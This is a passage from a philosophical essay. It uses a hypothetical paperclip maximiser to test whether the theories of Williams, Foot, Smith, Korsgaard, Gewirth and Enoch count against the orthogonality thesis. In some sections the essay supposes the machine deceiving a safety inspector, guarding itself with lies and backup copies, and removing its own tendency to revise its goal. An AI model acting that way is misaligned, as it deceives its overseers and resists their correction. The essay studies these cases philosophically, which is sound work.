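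The petrol example comes from Bernard Williams, whose essay *Internal and external reasons* (1979) connects the two questions. Williams calls everything that can move a person that person's subjective motivational set. It includes desires, loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to evaluate things in certain ways. On the *internal* reading, "he has a reason to do it" is true only if he could reach a motivation to do it by sound deliberation from this set, without relying on false beliefs. On the *external* reading, the claim can be true whatever the set contains.

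Williams's example of an external claim comes from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of reflection on what he cares about would lead him to enlist. Williams argues that the family's claim, taken externally, is false or at best confused:

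1. If something is a reason for Owen to enlist, he could enlist for that reason, and it would then help to explain his action.
2. Only something that motivates him can explain an intentional action of his.
3. An external reason can exist without motivating him. So it could help to explain his action only if he came to believe in it and this belief motivated him.
4. The new motivation would have to come from deliberating correctly. If his family's stirring speeches merely worked on his feelings, that would not show that he had a reason all along.
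5. But correct deliberation has to start from motivations he already has. If it could lead from those to enlisting, he had an internal reason in the first place.
6. So there are no purely external reasons.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth line, which anyone who thinks that a belief can produce a wholly new desire will reject. Williams makes the line easier to accept by counting a great deal as deliberation. For example, vividly imagining an outcome can create or destroy a desire, and he sees no sharp boundary between rational thought and conversion.

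In step 3, Williams grants that someone who believes he has a reason to do something will have some motivation to do it, though weakness of will may defeat it. If judging an act wrong also involves judging that one has a reason not to do it, then anyone who judges his own act wrong must have some motivation against it, and motivational internalism follows. Foot's view blocks this argument because she holds that a person can judge his act wrong without thinking he has any reason to avoid it. This is why Smith could count her as an externalist about motivation. But her view does not prove externalism, since an expressivist could agree with her about reasons and still hold that moral judgments consist of motivating attitudes.

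### A machine that acts wrongly and has no reason to stop

Suppose the paperclip maximiser is about to melt down a hospital for its steel. On Foot's 1972 view, this would be wrong even though the machine cares only about paperclips, just as the smoking-room rule applies to the departing member. But the machine has no reason to spare the hospital. It has not misjudged the suffering it will cause, and it is not defeating its own purposes.

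Williams's account gives the same result, and the machine is a better test of it than Owen is. People care about many things, so when someone denies having a reason to be kind, we can suspect that more reflection would uncover one. Imagination works on people partly by appealing to concerns they already have. The maximiser has only one final goal, so imagining the patients' fear can only show it how they are likely to behave. A machine with several loosely connected goals might be more like a person and have reasons it had not yet noticed. Williams also says that one can sensibly call a person cruel or selfish without claiming that he is irrational, and that the added suggestion of irrationality is "bluff".

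Foot's view is therefore compatible with both moral truth and the orthogonality thesis. Like Brink, she can allow that the machine knows every moral truth and is unmoved, but she adds that it may have no reason to be moved. Externalism about motivation alone leaves open that the machine has a strong reason to spare the hospital and isn't moved by it. Many philosophers would call this failure to respond to a reason irrational. The orthogonality thesis would then hold only because it is about intelligence in Bostrom's sense, not rationality. If Foot is right, the machine's indifference to the patients is not irrational, so on this point the thesis would hold even for rationality.

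According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Foot still held in 1972 that self-interest gives a person reasons regardless of what he wants, so she did not think that all reasons depend on desires. On this view, a maximiser about to turn its own parts into paperclips might be acting irrationally, if a machine can have interests apart from its goal. Williams would disagree, since he thinks that someone who has no interest in what he needs, and could not come to have one by deliberating, has no reason to pursue it.

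### Volunteers and the siege of Leningrad

Critics objected that Foot's view leaves morality without authority over people who don't care about it. She anticipated two versions of this complaint. The first is that a truly moral person does what is right because it is right, so someone who follows morality only for the sake of his own ends is not really moral. Foot traces this objection to Kant's belief that people who don't act out of respect for the moral law always pursue their own pleasure or happiness. She thinks Kant is mistaken about psychology, because a person can want other people's good for its own sake, as charity requires. Someone can be just because he loves truth and liberty and wants everyone to receive a certain minimum of respect. An honest man may want to live openly with his neighbours even when a lie would do no harm.

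The other complaint is that people *ought* to care about suffering and injustice, so a person who stops caring should start again. Foot agrees that he ought to, in the sense in which moral rules apply to everyone. She denies that this gives him a reason to adopt new ends, and says that people who think it does are trying to give the word "ought" a "magic force". She suggests that we want categorical imperatives because we fear that other people, or we ourselves, might stop caring. She replies that during the siege of Leningrad in the Second World War, only the loyalty and devotion that the city's people happened to share stood between them and the Germans, and this did not trouble them. She says people might be less likely to desert morality if they saw themselves as "volunteers banded together to fight for liberty and justice".

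Foot's comparison of moral people to volunteers is a good answer to someone who fears that decent people will give up morality once they learn that it depends on what they care about, but not to someone worried about agents who never cared about moral ends. The citizens of Leningrad also had their own lives to defend, whereas the maximiser loses nothing if liberty and justice disappear. But it is unclear how much a categorical reason would protect anyone. If the maximiser had such a reason to spare the hospital and ignored it, the patients would be no safer. Foot's view disappoints only those who hope that a sufficiently rational machine would have to respond to such a reason.

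### Why Foot changed her mind

Foot later came to think she had conceded too much. In *The Grammar of Goodness*, an interview published by Voorhoeve (2009), she says she had been "brash enough" to claim that reasons depend on desires. In a passage quoted in the forum discussion *Furthering Philippa Foot*, she also accepts her critics' charge that she had made right and wrong objective but reintroduced subjectivity through her account of rationality.

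The case of a farm boy from the Sudetenland troubled Foot. In February 1944 he wrote to his parents that he and a friend faced execution because they would rather die than join the SS. In *Rationality and Goodness* (2004), Foot asks how his choice could be rational. It did not serve his interests, since joining would have saved his life. A theory that bases rationality on present desires does not help either, because it is unrealistic to suppose that he no longer wanted to live.

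Foot takes her solution from her friend Warren Quinn. Philosophers usually begin with a theory of rational action and then try to show that moral action is rational under it. Quinn asked why rationality would matter so much if it could permit, or even require, disgraceful acts. He concluded that a theory of rationality is bad if it implies that someone should join the SS. Moral considerations are still not always decisive on this view. Foot allows, for instance, that a captured soldier may lie to save himself.

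A defender of desire-based reasons can answer Quinn that efficient pursuit of one's own ends matters to the person who has them, even if it sometimes leads to disgraceful acts. When Voorhoeve put this to her, Foot asked about a young smoker who doesn't care whether he gets lung cancer in twenty years. Most people would say he is being silly, whatever he currently wants. But if prudence is part of rationality regardless of desire, it is hard to explain why justice and charity are not. This argument is strong against Foot's own earlier position, which exempted only self-interest from the requirement that reasons depend on desire, but weaker against Williams, who made no such exception.

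### What kind of thing is a paperclip maximiser?

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), Foot bases her new account of rationality on the way we evaluate living things. An owl with poor night vision is defective because owls need to see in the dark to live as owls do, whereas a blue tit without its patch of blue is merely unusual because the patch plays no such role. Human beings need justice, charity and courage in much the same way as owls need night vision, so a person who sees no reason to be just has a defective will. Foot does not reduce goodness to whatever helps people survive and reproduce, and says, for example, that choosing not to have children is not a defect. Good practical reasoning must take account of what human beings need, so its standards are relative to the species.

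Foot's account of natural goodness is hard to apply to a machine because, as *Foot's Grammar of Goodness* quotes her, such goodness belongs only to "living things themselves and to their parts, characteristics, and operations". Foot does recognise a secondary kind of goodness in artefacts such as houses, but it depends on people's interests. By that standard, a paperclip maximiser is excellent if its owners want only paperclips, and terrible if it destroys something else they want, such as a hospital. Both judgements concern its usefulness to people and do not show that it reasons badly.

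A maximiser that repaired and copied itself might count as alive in a broad sense. Its form of life would then require steel and accurate forecasts. Maximisers that depended on one another might also need to keep their promises to each other. None of this would give them a reason to care about people. A maximiser that began to spare hospitals for the patients' sake might even be defective, like an owl that cannot see in the dark.

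If someone judged the machine by human standards, perhaps because it operates among people and talks with them, it would be thoroughly vicious. It could still exist, just as an owl with poor night vision can exist despite being defective. Foot makes a similar concession about a "cool calculating man" who will never care about morality. She tells Voorhoeve that "irrational" may not be quite the right word for him, but that he fails to recognise something that is a reason. He may still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

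Foot's later view would conflict with the orthogonality thesis only if "intelligence" included practical rationality in her sense, which she identifies with wisdom. No human being could then be both supremely intelligent and indifferent to justice. Extending the conflict to artificial minds would require an argument that they share the standards of the human species. Foot's change of mind therefore gives morality more authority over people, but not obviously over machines. If moral judgments evaluate human wills, it also becomes less clear that the maximiser acts *wrongly*, although a person who deliberately built it to destroy hospitals would certainly have a defective will.

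## Rationalist internalism, on which a rational agent is moved by its moral judgments

Smith's solution to the puzzle keeps all three claims but weakens the second to conditional internalism, on which anyone unmoved by her own moral judgment is practically irrational. The paperclip maximiser that writes ethics papers could then sincerely judge it wrong to melt down a hospital and be unmoved, but it would be irrational. This leaves a gap at the third step of the intelligence-to-morality argument. If grasping a moral truth guarantees a motive only in rational agents, a defender of the argument must also show that enough intelligence makes an agent practically rational.

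### What one's fully rational self would want

According to Smith, a person has a normative reason to do something if her fully rational self would want her to do it in her actual circumstances. Smith (2004), in *Ethics and the A Priori*, treats this fully rational self as an adviser rather than an example to copy. Overton (1996), reviewing an earlier essay of Smith's, explains that a nervous person's rational self would stay calm in a crisis, but she may be unable to. She therefore does better to ask what that self would want her to do, given her nerves.

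Moral judgments, for Smith, are beliefs about what all of us would want if we were fully rational. His charity example shows how this is supposed to reconcile the three claims:

1. Smith judges that he ought to give to famine relief. He thereby believes that he would want himself to give if he were fully rational, and that every other fully rational agent would agree. This is a belief about a matter of fact, as cognitivism requires.
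2. If he has no desire to give, he lacks a desire that he believes he would have if he were fully rational. His state of mind is then less coherent than it could be, so he is to that extent irrational. This is conditional internalism.
3. If he is rational, he acquires the desire. Together with his belief that handing money to the collector is a way of giving, it moves him to act. The moral belief and the desire are still distinct, because an irrational person could have one without the other. The Humean theory therefore survives.

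Smith attributes the person's new desire to a general tendency of rational creatures to become more coherent, rather than to a further desire. He therefore accepts the Humean theory of motivation but rejects Hume's view that reason cannot criticise desires. The requirement forbids only having the belief without the desire, so a person can meet it by giving up the belief instead of acquiring the desire.

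In *Belief, reason, and motivation*, Copp (1997) rejects both Smith's analysis of reasons and his defence of the link between judgment and motivation. Much depends on what "rational" means. Faraci and McPherson warn that if it meant responding properly to whatever reasons there are, conditional internalism might reveal a lot about rationality but little about moral judgment. They recommend a thinner notion, structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together. Structural irrationality, such as believing both that it is raining and that it isn't, sounds like a fault a superintelligence would avoid.

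### Whether intelligence brings full rationality

Smith adapted his conditions for full rationality from Williams. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, describes them, and they come to roughly this:

- The agent has no false beliefs.
- She has all relevant true beliefs.
- She deliberates correctly. She imagines her options vividly, makes no mistakes about means to ends, and can work out what a vague aim amounts to, such as what would make for an entertaining evening.
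- She is not depressed, apathetic or in a similar condition.
- Her desires form a coherent and unified set.

These conditions are stricter than ordinary reasonableness. Someone who leaves a building because of a false fire alarm is acting reasonably, but she isn't fully rational in Smith's sense, because she falsely believes there is a fire.

A superintelligence would come closer than any human to meeting the conditions on belief, though presumably no physical mind could know everything relevant. In Smith (2024), *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, the required knowledge concerns means to ends. It could not include moral truths without making the analysis circular, because moral truths are supposed to consist in what fully rational agents would want. The condition on deliberation is mostly about prediction and planning, which is what Bostrom means by intelligence. Smith now takes vivid imagination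 to require that someone who is pleased when she imagines an outcome also be disposed to bring it about, so a maximiser that feels nothing about what it imagines meets this requirement trivially.

Coherence is harder to classify. An agent that prefers steel to copper, copper to tin, and tin to steel would pay a small fee for each exchange and end up with the metal it started with, so a good planner has a motive to get rid of such preferences. But Smith also wants desires to be general and unified, and he expects a rational person to revise even what she wants for its own sake to achieve this. Skill at planning doesn't include that kind of revision. Intelligence therefore seems to bring most, but not all, of what Smith calls full rationality. The remaining question is whether a maximiser that made its desires coherent would stop wanting paperclips.

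### Making the maximiser's desires coherent

Smith models the process on what John Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their general principles and their particular judgments until they fit together. Suppose a woman wants to help a neighbour whose house has burned down, a colleague who is ill and a lost child at a railway station. She might ask whether her desires would make more sense if she also wanted anyone in trouble to get help. This general desire would justify the others and lead her to want to help people she has never met. In a passage Overton quotes, Smith says systematic reasoning "creates new underived desires and destroys old".

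The paperclip maximiser can go through the same procedure. It wants to melt down the hospital, buy a wire mill and deceive a safety inspector. Its final goal justifies these desires, since each is a means to more paperclips, so only the final goal itself is left to justify.

Suppose the machine tries adding a desire for as much stationery as possible. This desire would be more general, but the machine would still have a single final goal, so its desires would be no more unified than before. If it also kept a separate desire for paperclips, it would have two final goals to weigh against each other, and its desires would be less unified. It would not have begun to care about the patients in either case. A desire for things that are useful to people would bring it closer to caring about them. But the maximiser values paperclips that are never used just as much as those that are, so a desire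 for useful things would replace its goal rather than justify it.

A desire for paperclips seems general enough to be rational, since it mentions no particular person, place or date. It is more general than a desire for paperclips from one factory in Ohio, and seems at least as general as a utilitarian's desire for pleasure. An objector could insist that only desires for important things count as general, but this would assume what the procedure was supposed to show. Smith now grants that people can want very different things for their own sake without any apparent lack of generality, coherence or unity.

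A machine with several final goals might change more. Suppose its training has left it with a strong desire for paperclips and faint wishes that hospital patients not suffer and that children be safe. Reflection could expand the faint wishes into a concern for everyone, as it did for the woman. It could also remove them as odd exceptions in a mind otherwise devoted to paperclips. Both results would be more unified than the starting point. Overton points out that reason doesn't necessarily require a move to a more unified state, since many other states may serve as well. We would need some further reason to expect reflection to make such a machine kinder.

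### Would all rational agents want the same things?

A single final goal is already coherent, so Smith's case against the maximiser has to rest on his 1994 convergence claim, that all fully rational agents would have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He explains in 2024 that this claim had to cover every possible agent. If everyone who actually exists happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident, since there could have been agents who wanted something else. If Smith's claim is true, no fully rational agent is a paperclip maximiser.

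The claim allows for differences in taste. Smith prefers beer to wine, but he can agree that someone with the opposite preference has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel limits this allowance with Gibbard's distinction between mere tastes and ideals. Disliking spinach is a mere taste if the person is willing to eat it should she come to like it. Opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because a person who holds it wants not to be cruel *even if* she comes to enjoy cruelty. The maximiser's desire for paperclips resembles an ideal, because the machine does not want to switch to staples if its preferences change. Fully rational agents would have to share their ideals, so Smith cannot treat the desire for paperclips as a harmless taste.

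Smith had two arguments that normative reasons require this sort of convergence. The first was that without it, people who seem to disagree about reasons would be talking past each other, each about reasons relative to himself. Sobel replies that two people can disagree about what a third person has reason to do. The second was that facts about what an agent happens to want are arbitrary, and arbitrary facts can't justify anything. Sobel replies that his liking for chocolate ice cream is arbitrary and still gives him a reason to choose it. He adds that it would be absurd if nobody had a reason to avoid pain merely because rational agents failed to converge. Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the daleks*, argues that people can take their moral commitments seriously without expecting every rational agent to share them. Smith replies in *The Non-arbitrariness of Reasons* (1999) that this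 kind of anti-rationalism is itself implausible.

Suppose Smith is right that reasons require convergence, but rational agents would not converge. Smith accepts that error theory would then be true. The maximiser would have no normative reason to make paperclips, since nobody would have a normative reason to do anything. It would still make them, because on the Humean theory a desire and a means-end belief are enough for action.

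In 1994 Smith appealed to the history of moral argument to show that rational agents *would* converge. People often come to agree, and some disagreements that once seemed permanent have disappeared. Sobel objects that much of this agreement was among people who already shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. Some of it depended on religious authority, or on potential objectors being badly placed to object. Smith would need cases in which facts and logic alone led people from radically different cultures to agree. Even agreement among all humans would be weak evidence about every possible agent, because a mind that starts out caring only about paperclips is very different from any human mind.

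Smith now thinks that his 1994 argument was "a failure". He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who carefully consider each other's arguments. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist. If ideal reasoners must agree, at least one of them is not ideal, presumably because he began from bad premises. But we can't identify the bad premises by appealing to the moral truth, since on Smith's account the moral truth is whatever ideal reasoners agree on. In the 1994 book, Smith blamed persistent disagreement on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he never explained what these were without assuming the right answer. He has since tried to derive some shared desires from the nature of agency itself.

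Smith also used the charge of arrogance to answer Gilbert Harman's example of a successful criminal who sees no reason to stop harming other people. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this reply is inadequate. The reply fits the maximiser even less well, because the machine can listen to every argument and admit that everybody else wants something different, without thinking that they have made a mistake. Suppose it also checks itself for errors and incoherence, finds none, and still wants only paperclips. It then has evidence that fully rational agents do not converge, and so that moral judgments, as Smith analyses them, are false. If it draws that conclusion, its indifference to morality no longer conflicts with any of its beliefs. Smith could insist that the machine must have overlooked some incoherence, but he would have to show what the incoherence is.

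### Future Tuesdays and coherent eccentrics

Many people feel sure that some desires are irrational even when they can't find any incoherence in them. The standard example is Parfit's hedonist, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom allows that this man could still plan perfectly well, and he makes the same point about morality. Even if any fully rational agent would understand the moral facts and be moved by them, a machine might lack whatever extra faculty this takes and still reason flawlessly about means and ends.

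The man may not be so good at planning, because in Parfit's description he cares about his pain in the normal way once Tuesday arrives. He books an agonising operation for Tuesday to avoid a slight pain on Wednesday, then tries to cancel it when he wakes up on Tuesday. The philosopher Sharon Street, who defends such characters in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, observes that his earlier and later selves work against each other. So she also considers a man, Indy, who remains indifferent on the Tuesday itself. Indy feels the pain but is detached from it, like a Buddhist monk on hot coals, and does not seem obviously irrational.

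Richard Chappell objects, in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that Indy may not really be indifferent to *Tuesdays*. If his detachment keeps him from suffering, he has an ordinary reason to prefer pain on that day. Chappell's test is to have Indy choose between moderate suffering on a Wednesday and intense suffering on a Tuesday that he will be made to believe is a Wednesday, which switches off his detachment. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering just as other people do, but otherwise he seems as irrational as Parfit's original hedonist.

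Chappell is probably right that most people would find the choice of Tuesday irrational, but someone who makes it gets what he prefers, so he need not have miscalculated. Suppose a paperclip maximiser counts only the paperclips that exist on days other than Tuesday. If this preference is stable, the machine can plan as well as any other maximiser, doing its repairs on Tuesdays and melting down old paperclips to make better ones by Wednesday. If it instead began to care about Tuesday's paperclips each time Tuesday arrived, it would keep disrupting its own repairs. A good planner would want to stop this, but it could do so without giving up its arbitrary indifference to Tuesdays.

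Street's coherent eccentrics also include an ideally coherent Caligula, whom she takes from Gibbard. This imaginary version of the notoriously cruel Roman emperor aims only to make other people suffer, and he has no false beliefs or conflicting desires. Street thinks that an agent's reasons depend on what the agent already values, so Caligula makes no mistake in trying to make others suffer. By the same reasoning, the maximiser makes no mistake in pursuing paperclips.

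If Street is right, the orthogonality thesis could extend from intelligence to rationality, at least as far as coherence is concerned. If Smith's 1994 view is right, Caligula would lose his desire for suffering if he became fully rational. Until then, he could still organise torture very efficiently, which is all the orthogonality thesis requires.

### When irrationality would reduce capability

Rationalist internalism therefore does not contradict the orthogonality thesis. Combined with the convergence claim, it would contradict the stronger thesis that a fully *rational* agent can have any final goal. This would be an objection to Bostrom only if an agent with an irrational goal must be worse at prediction, planning or means-end reasoning.

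One could argue that a single capacity for coherence underlies both moral motivation and reasoning in general. Smith holds that a general tendency towards coherence leads people from moral belief to desire, and the same tendency presumably helps them notice contradictions in their beliefs and repair their plans. A machine that lacked it would reason badly about steel as well as about morality. Some human cases fit this suggestion. Faraci and McPherson note that a depressed person who isn't moved by his moral judgments will also struggle to do what he thinks would make him feel better. They add that some researchers have found significant deficits in practical reasoning in psychopaths.

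But people are often irrational in one area and not in others. A brilliant engineer may be unable to give up smoking even though she is convinced she should. Since the orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, one workable design would be enough to defend it. A machine might have a mechanism that corrects its beliefs and plans, but none that adjusts its final goal to fit its beliefs about what a fully rational agent would want. The objector would have to show that no such machine could be highly intelligent.

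Suppose two machines are alike except that one acquires whatever desires it believes it would have if it were fully rational, and the other doesn't. The objector needs to identify a task, such as forecasting the price of steel or designing a bridge, at which the second machine must do worse. Keeping a hospital open would not count, because the second machine isn't trying to do that. Nothing in Smith's account of what is wrong with the second machine suggests such a task.

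The maximiser might even have a motive to make itself less coherent, and so less rational in Smith's sense. Bostrom, like Dung, thinks that agents usually have a motive to protect their final goals. If the maximiser expected that a tendency towards coherence would one day replace its goal with a concern for patients, it would want to remove that tendency or confine it to its beliefs and plans, because it would make more paperclips if it kept its goal.

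## Constitutivism, on which agency itself brings moral norms

Smith now looks for shared desires in what it is to be an agent, and no longer expects all rational agents to come to want the same things by reflecting on their existing desires. Philosophers call his new strategy constitutivism. Constitutivists hope to derive moral norms from some aim, capacity or norm that is constitutive of agency, meaning that nothing could be an agent without it.

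As Ferrero explains in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), norms that come from agency itself would differ from the rules of a game. The rule that bishops move diagonally binds only people who have a reason to play chess, and anyone can stop playing. Nobody can stop being an agent so easily, since deciding to give up chess is itself an action. Constitutivists therefore have to show both that moral norms follow from the nature of agency and that agency is not optional in the way chess is.

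If constitutivist arguments succeed, a paperclip maximiser that decides to melt down a hospital is already subject to moral norms, even if it has never thought about ethics or discovered any moral facts. The intelligence-to-morality argument, by contrast, requires the machine to learn that killing is wrong and then to be motivated by that knowledge. Constitutivism does not require giving up any of the three claims in Smith's puzzle, and Smith himself keeps all three.

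Much depends on what counts as an agent. Ferrero means a being that can shape its conduct in response to reasons, ask for them, and give them. The orthogonality thesis requires only a system that pursues a final goal by predicting and planning.

### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

Gewirth argues in *Reason and Morality* that an agent who denies the rights of others contradicts itself. He writes from the agent's own point of view, so each step is supposed to be something that it must accept simply because it acts for purposes. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, lists the main steps, following a summary by Deryck Beyleveld. With some of Gewirth's reasons filled in, they are roughly these:

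1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
2. I regard this purpose as good, in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I could not act for any purpose without some freedom and well-being.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that I have a right to them, and that others ought not to take them away.
6. My ground for claiming this right is only that I am an agent with purposes. Other agents with purposes have the same ground.
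7. So I must accept that they have the same right.

The move from the fourth line to the fifth is the hardest to defend. A chess player needs her queen, but she doesn't think her opponent ought not to take it. Gewirth argues that someone who denies having the right must accept that others may interfere, and that this clashes with her view that she must keep what she needs. But the chess player accepts that her opponent may take the queen and still does everything she can to prevent it.

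The paperclip maximiser can take the same attitude. It needs working processors and a supply of steel, and it will guard them. Kornai notes that Gewirth's freedom and well-being resemble the intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, that Bostrom expects agents to pursue whatever their final goals are. The machine can pursue them with locks, lies and backup copies without thinking that anyone *ought* to leave it alone. If it did make such a demand purely from its own point of view, consistency would require it to admit that the patients make a similar demand from theirs, but it would not follow that the machine has to comply.

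### Kornai's proposal to bind machines with a proof

Kornai thinks Gewirth's argument could protect humanity from artificial agents, and Armstrong cites him as an example of the view that the orthogonality thesis opposes. Kornai calculates that adequate safety would allow at most one error in 10<sup>64</sup> logical operations. The best measurements in physics are accurate to about 12 digits, so he concludes that only mathematics, not a physical lock, could provide enough assurance. He proposes turning Gewirth's argument into a formally verified proof. If the proof contained no errors, he says, it would "trump" the orthogonality thesis for any machine able to understand it. E. J. Bond complained that Gewirth reduces moral evil to logical error, but Kornai welcomes this consequence because more competent machines would then restrain less competent ones.

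David Fuenmayor and Christoph Benzmüller have since encoded a version of Gewirth's argument in a proof assistant, a program that can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises but not whether the premises are true. If the proof relies on a premise that links necessary goods to rights, an artificial agent can reject that premise without contradicting itself.

Kornai compares the result he wants with the theorem that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, which constrains a superintelligence as much as a schoolchild. The comparison seems to fail, because a machine can't square the circle even if it disbelieves the theorem, but it could violate even a perfect version of Gewirth's proof and melt down the hospital. The proof would establish only that the machine's commitments were inconsistent when it did so. Kornai sees part of this problem, admitting that the pain of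 contradiction is "relatively mild" and that people function in a self-contradictory state all the time.

He also worries that a machine might not see humans as agents with purposes, just as people use earthworms as bait without hesitation. A superintelligence would presumably notice that people have purposes, since it would struggle to predict them otherwise, but it might still set a standard for agency that humans can't meet.

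### Korsgaard's argument from self-constitution to humanity

Christine Korsgaard starts from a richer idea of agency than Gewirth's. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) and *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues roughly as follows:

1. A self-conscious agent can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. To go ahead, she needs a reason.
2. If her strongest desire simply caused her body to move, the movement would not be *hers*. To act, she has to choose on a principle that she identifies with. By doing this she makes herself into a single, unified agent, which Korsgaard calls self-constitution.
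3. Her principles come from practical identities, such as being a parent, a teacher or someone's friend.
4. She could give up any one of these identities, but she needs some identity in order to have reasons at all. She has this need as a reflective being, which is what Korsgaard means by her humanity. So when she treats any identity as a source of reasons, she values her own humanity.
5. Reasons are public, meaning that one person's reasons can have force for another. So she cannot value her own humanity without valuing everyone's.

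The last step is the most vulnerable. In a passage quoted in Samuel's *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* (2023), Korsgaard accepts that if reasons were essentially private, consistency would not force me to take yours into account. She uses everyday cases to support the claim that reasons are public. If I call out your name and you walk on, you are ignoring me, because you can't hear the call as mere noise.

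A paperclip maximiser can treat a plea as information. When someone begs for her life, the machine learns where she is and whether she is likely to run. It fully understands what she is asking for, but it can predict and plan without treating her plea as a reason to stop.

The earlier steps may not apply to the machine either. With a single final goal, it has no rival desires to unify, and it can plan without asking whether the goal is worth having. Korsgaard allows that animals act, guided by instincts they did not choose, and the machine could resemble an animal with one instinct and an extraordinary ability to plan. If it did ask why it should make paperclips, it need not trace their value back to its own need for reasons, because it wants paperclips to exist even if it stops wanting them.

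Samuel reports something like a consensus that no theory of agency thin enough to be uncontroversial can yield substantive moral requirements. He also worries about the kind of duty Korsgaard's argument would produce. If I promise myself to smile at strangers more often, my duty is about the strangers, but I don't owe it to them. Korsgaard's agent might similarly respect others only because of what she owes herself. This is a serious objection to a theory of morality, but it matters less to the people she respects, since she would respect them either way.

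David Velleman proposes a different constitutive aim, making oneself intelligible. The maximiser meets this standard very well, because everything it does makes sense as a way of getting more paperclips.

### Smith's argument from ideal agency

Smith (2013), in *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, begins with a man who tortures a baby for fun. If fun is all the man wants for its own sake, and he makes no mistake about how to get it, then on Hume's view he is not irrational. Smith keeps the Humean account of action, but he wants to show that reason can criticise the man's final desires. In outline, the argument in this and later papers runs:

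1. Some kinds of thing set their own standard of goodness, as a good toaster is one that toasts well. An agent is a thing with the capacity to find out what its world is like and the capacity to satisfy its final desires in it. So an ideal agent has and exercises both capacities to the full, whatever else it wants.
2. The two capacities can conflict. Someone who badly wants to believe that she is healthy could satisfy that desire by ignoring her symptoms. So an ideal agent must also have a final desire not to interfere with its own exercise of its capacity for knowledge.
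3. Inquiry and action take time, so an agent depends on its later selves. An ideal agent therefore wants to help itself to have these capacities in the future, and not to interfere when it exercises them.
4. It would be arbitrary to care about these capacities only in oneself. So an ideal agent wants to help every agent to have them, and not to interfere with any agent's exercise of them.
5. An agent has a reason to do what its ideal counterpart would want it to do. So every agent has a reason to help and not to interfere.

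In *The Ethics of Agency* (2025), Smith defends two moral principles that have to be weighed against each other, one similar to a principle of duty and the other to a principle about good consequences. He also holds that moral considerations have to be weighed against non-moral ones.

Smith's argument bears on the orthogonality thesis because his ideal agent excels at what Bostrom calls intelligence. If a machine could not become very good at finding things out and getting what it wants without also wanting to help other agents, that would count against the thesis. The second step does not establish this. A machine that deceives itself will plan badly, but the maximiser already has a motive to avoid self-deception, because it wants paperclips rather than the belief that there are paperclips, and false beliefs would lead to fewer of them. It can protect its capacity for knowledge as a means,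 without any new final desire.

The fourth step is weaker still. By its own standards, the maximiser has a good reason to treat its later self differently from a patient, because its later self will make paperclips. Calling this distinction morally arbitrary would assume the moral requirements that the argument is supposed to establish. Caring about the patients' capacities also would not make the maximiser better at using its own.

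*Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources* defends Smith against two general objections that it attributes to Michael Bukoski. The first is that the case for these constitutive desires relies on indefensible premises, and the second is that Smith's analysis of reasons cannot make such desires normatively significant. Even if the first objection fails, the second has some force for the maximiser. Suppose an ideal version of the machine would want to help the patients. The actual machine wants only paperclips, and it can ask why it should care what a differently motivated machine would want. Smith would say that having a reason consists in what one's ideal version would want. The machine could accept this definition and still have no motive to do what it has a reason to do under that definition.

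### Whether the norm constrains or only assesses

Chess has rules that define the game and standards for playing it well. Someone who insists on moving her bishop like a rook is not playing chess, whereas someone who carelessly gives away her queen is playing it badly. A machine that systematically violates moral norms is not an agent if those norms are like the rule about bishops, but it is an agent, though a bad one, if they are more like the standards of good play.

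Neither verdict prevents the machine from melting down the hospital. Ferrero mentions that the rule-like interpretation also creates a problem for constitutivists. If only perfect agents were agents, nobody could criticise an agent for acting badly. Constitutivists therefore need to allow for agents that fall short of the norm, and a paperclip maximiser may be one of them.

Judging how well something meets its standard also doesn't settle what to do. Ferrero's encyclopedia entry *Constitutivism, Moral* gives the example of a perfect knife, which we might have a conclusive reason to destroy if someone could use it to kill. Similarly, the maximiser could agree that it is a defective agent but see no reason to repair itself, since a better agent would make fewer paperclips.

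To contradict the orthogonality thesis, a constitutivist has to show that nothing that predicts and plans well can break the norm. Contradictory commitments or a divided will might damage a machine's planning, which would partly support the constitutivist, but the maximiser's commitments seem consistent and its will is unusually undivided. Smith promises moral choices only from people who can respond rationally to their situation and who use that ability. A machine could be very capable without fully meeting this condition.

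### Enoch's shmagent

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch argues against constitutivism, whatever aim or norm it treats as constitutive of agency. He imagines someone who grants that agents necessarily aim at, say, self-constitution, but asks why he should be an agent. This person says he would be "perfectly happy being a shmagent", something very similar to an agent but without the constitutive aim.

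Enoch argues that an activity's norms don't by themselves give anyone a reason to follow them. *The Shmagency Question* (Silverstein 2015) illustrates this with a chess game in a collapsing building. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but the player should run. The norms of chess matter to her only if she has a reason to be playing. If agency is similar, its norms matter only to those who have a reason to be agents, and that reason can't come from agency itself.

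Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways: every other activity is also an exercise of agency, and nobody can step outside agency to judge whether it is worthwhile, because weighing reasons is something agents do. A shmagent who seriously asks for a reason to be an agent is therefore already an agent. Ferrero allows that beings wholly indifferent to the norms of agency can exist, but they cannot take part in the argument, and one that uttered Enoch's words would only be reciting them, like a trained parrot.

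Enoch then suggests that someone might take part in agency half-heartedly, under protest. Ferrero answers that a person can pretend to play chess without playing it, but pretending to act is still acting. Enoch also doubts that something has authority over us just because we can't escape it. Silverstein illustrates this worry with a person falling from a great height, for whom it is useless to ask whether she should be falling.

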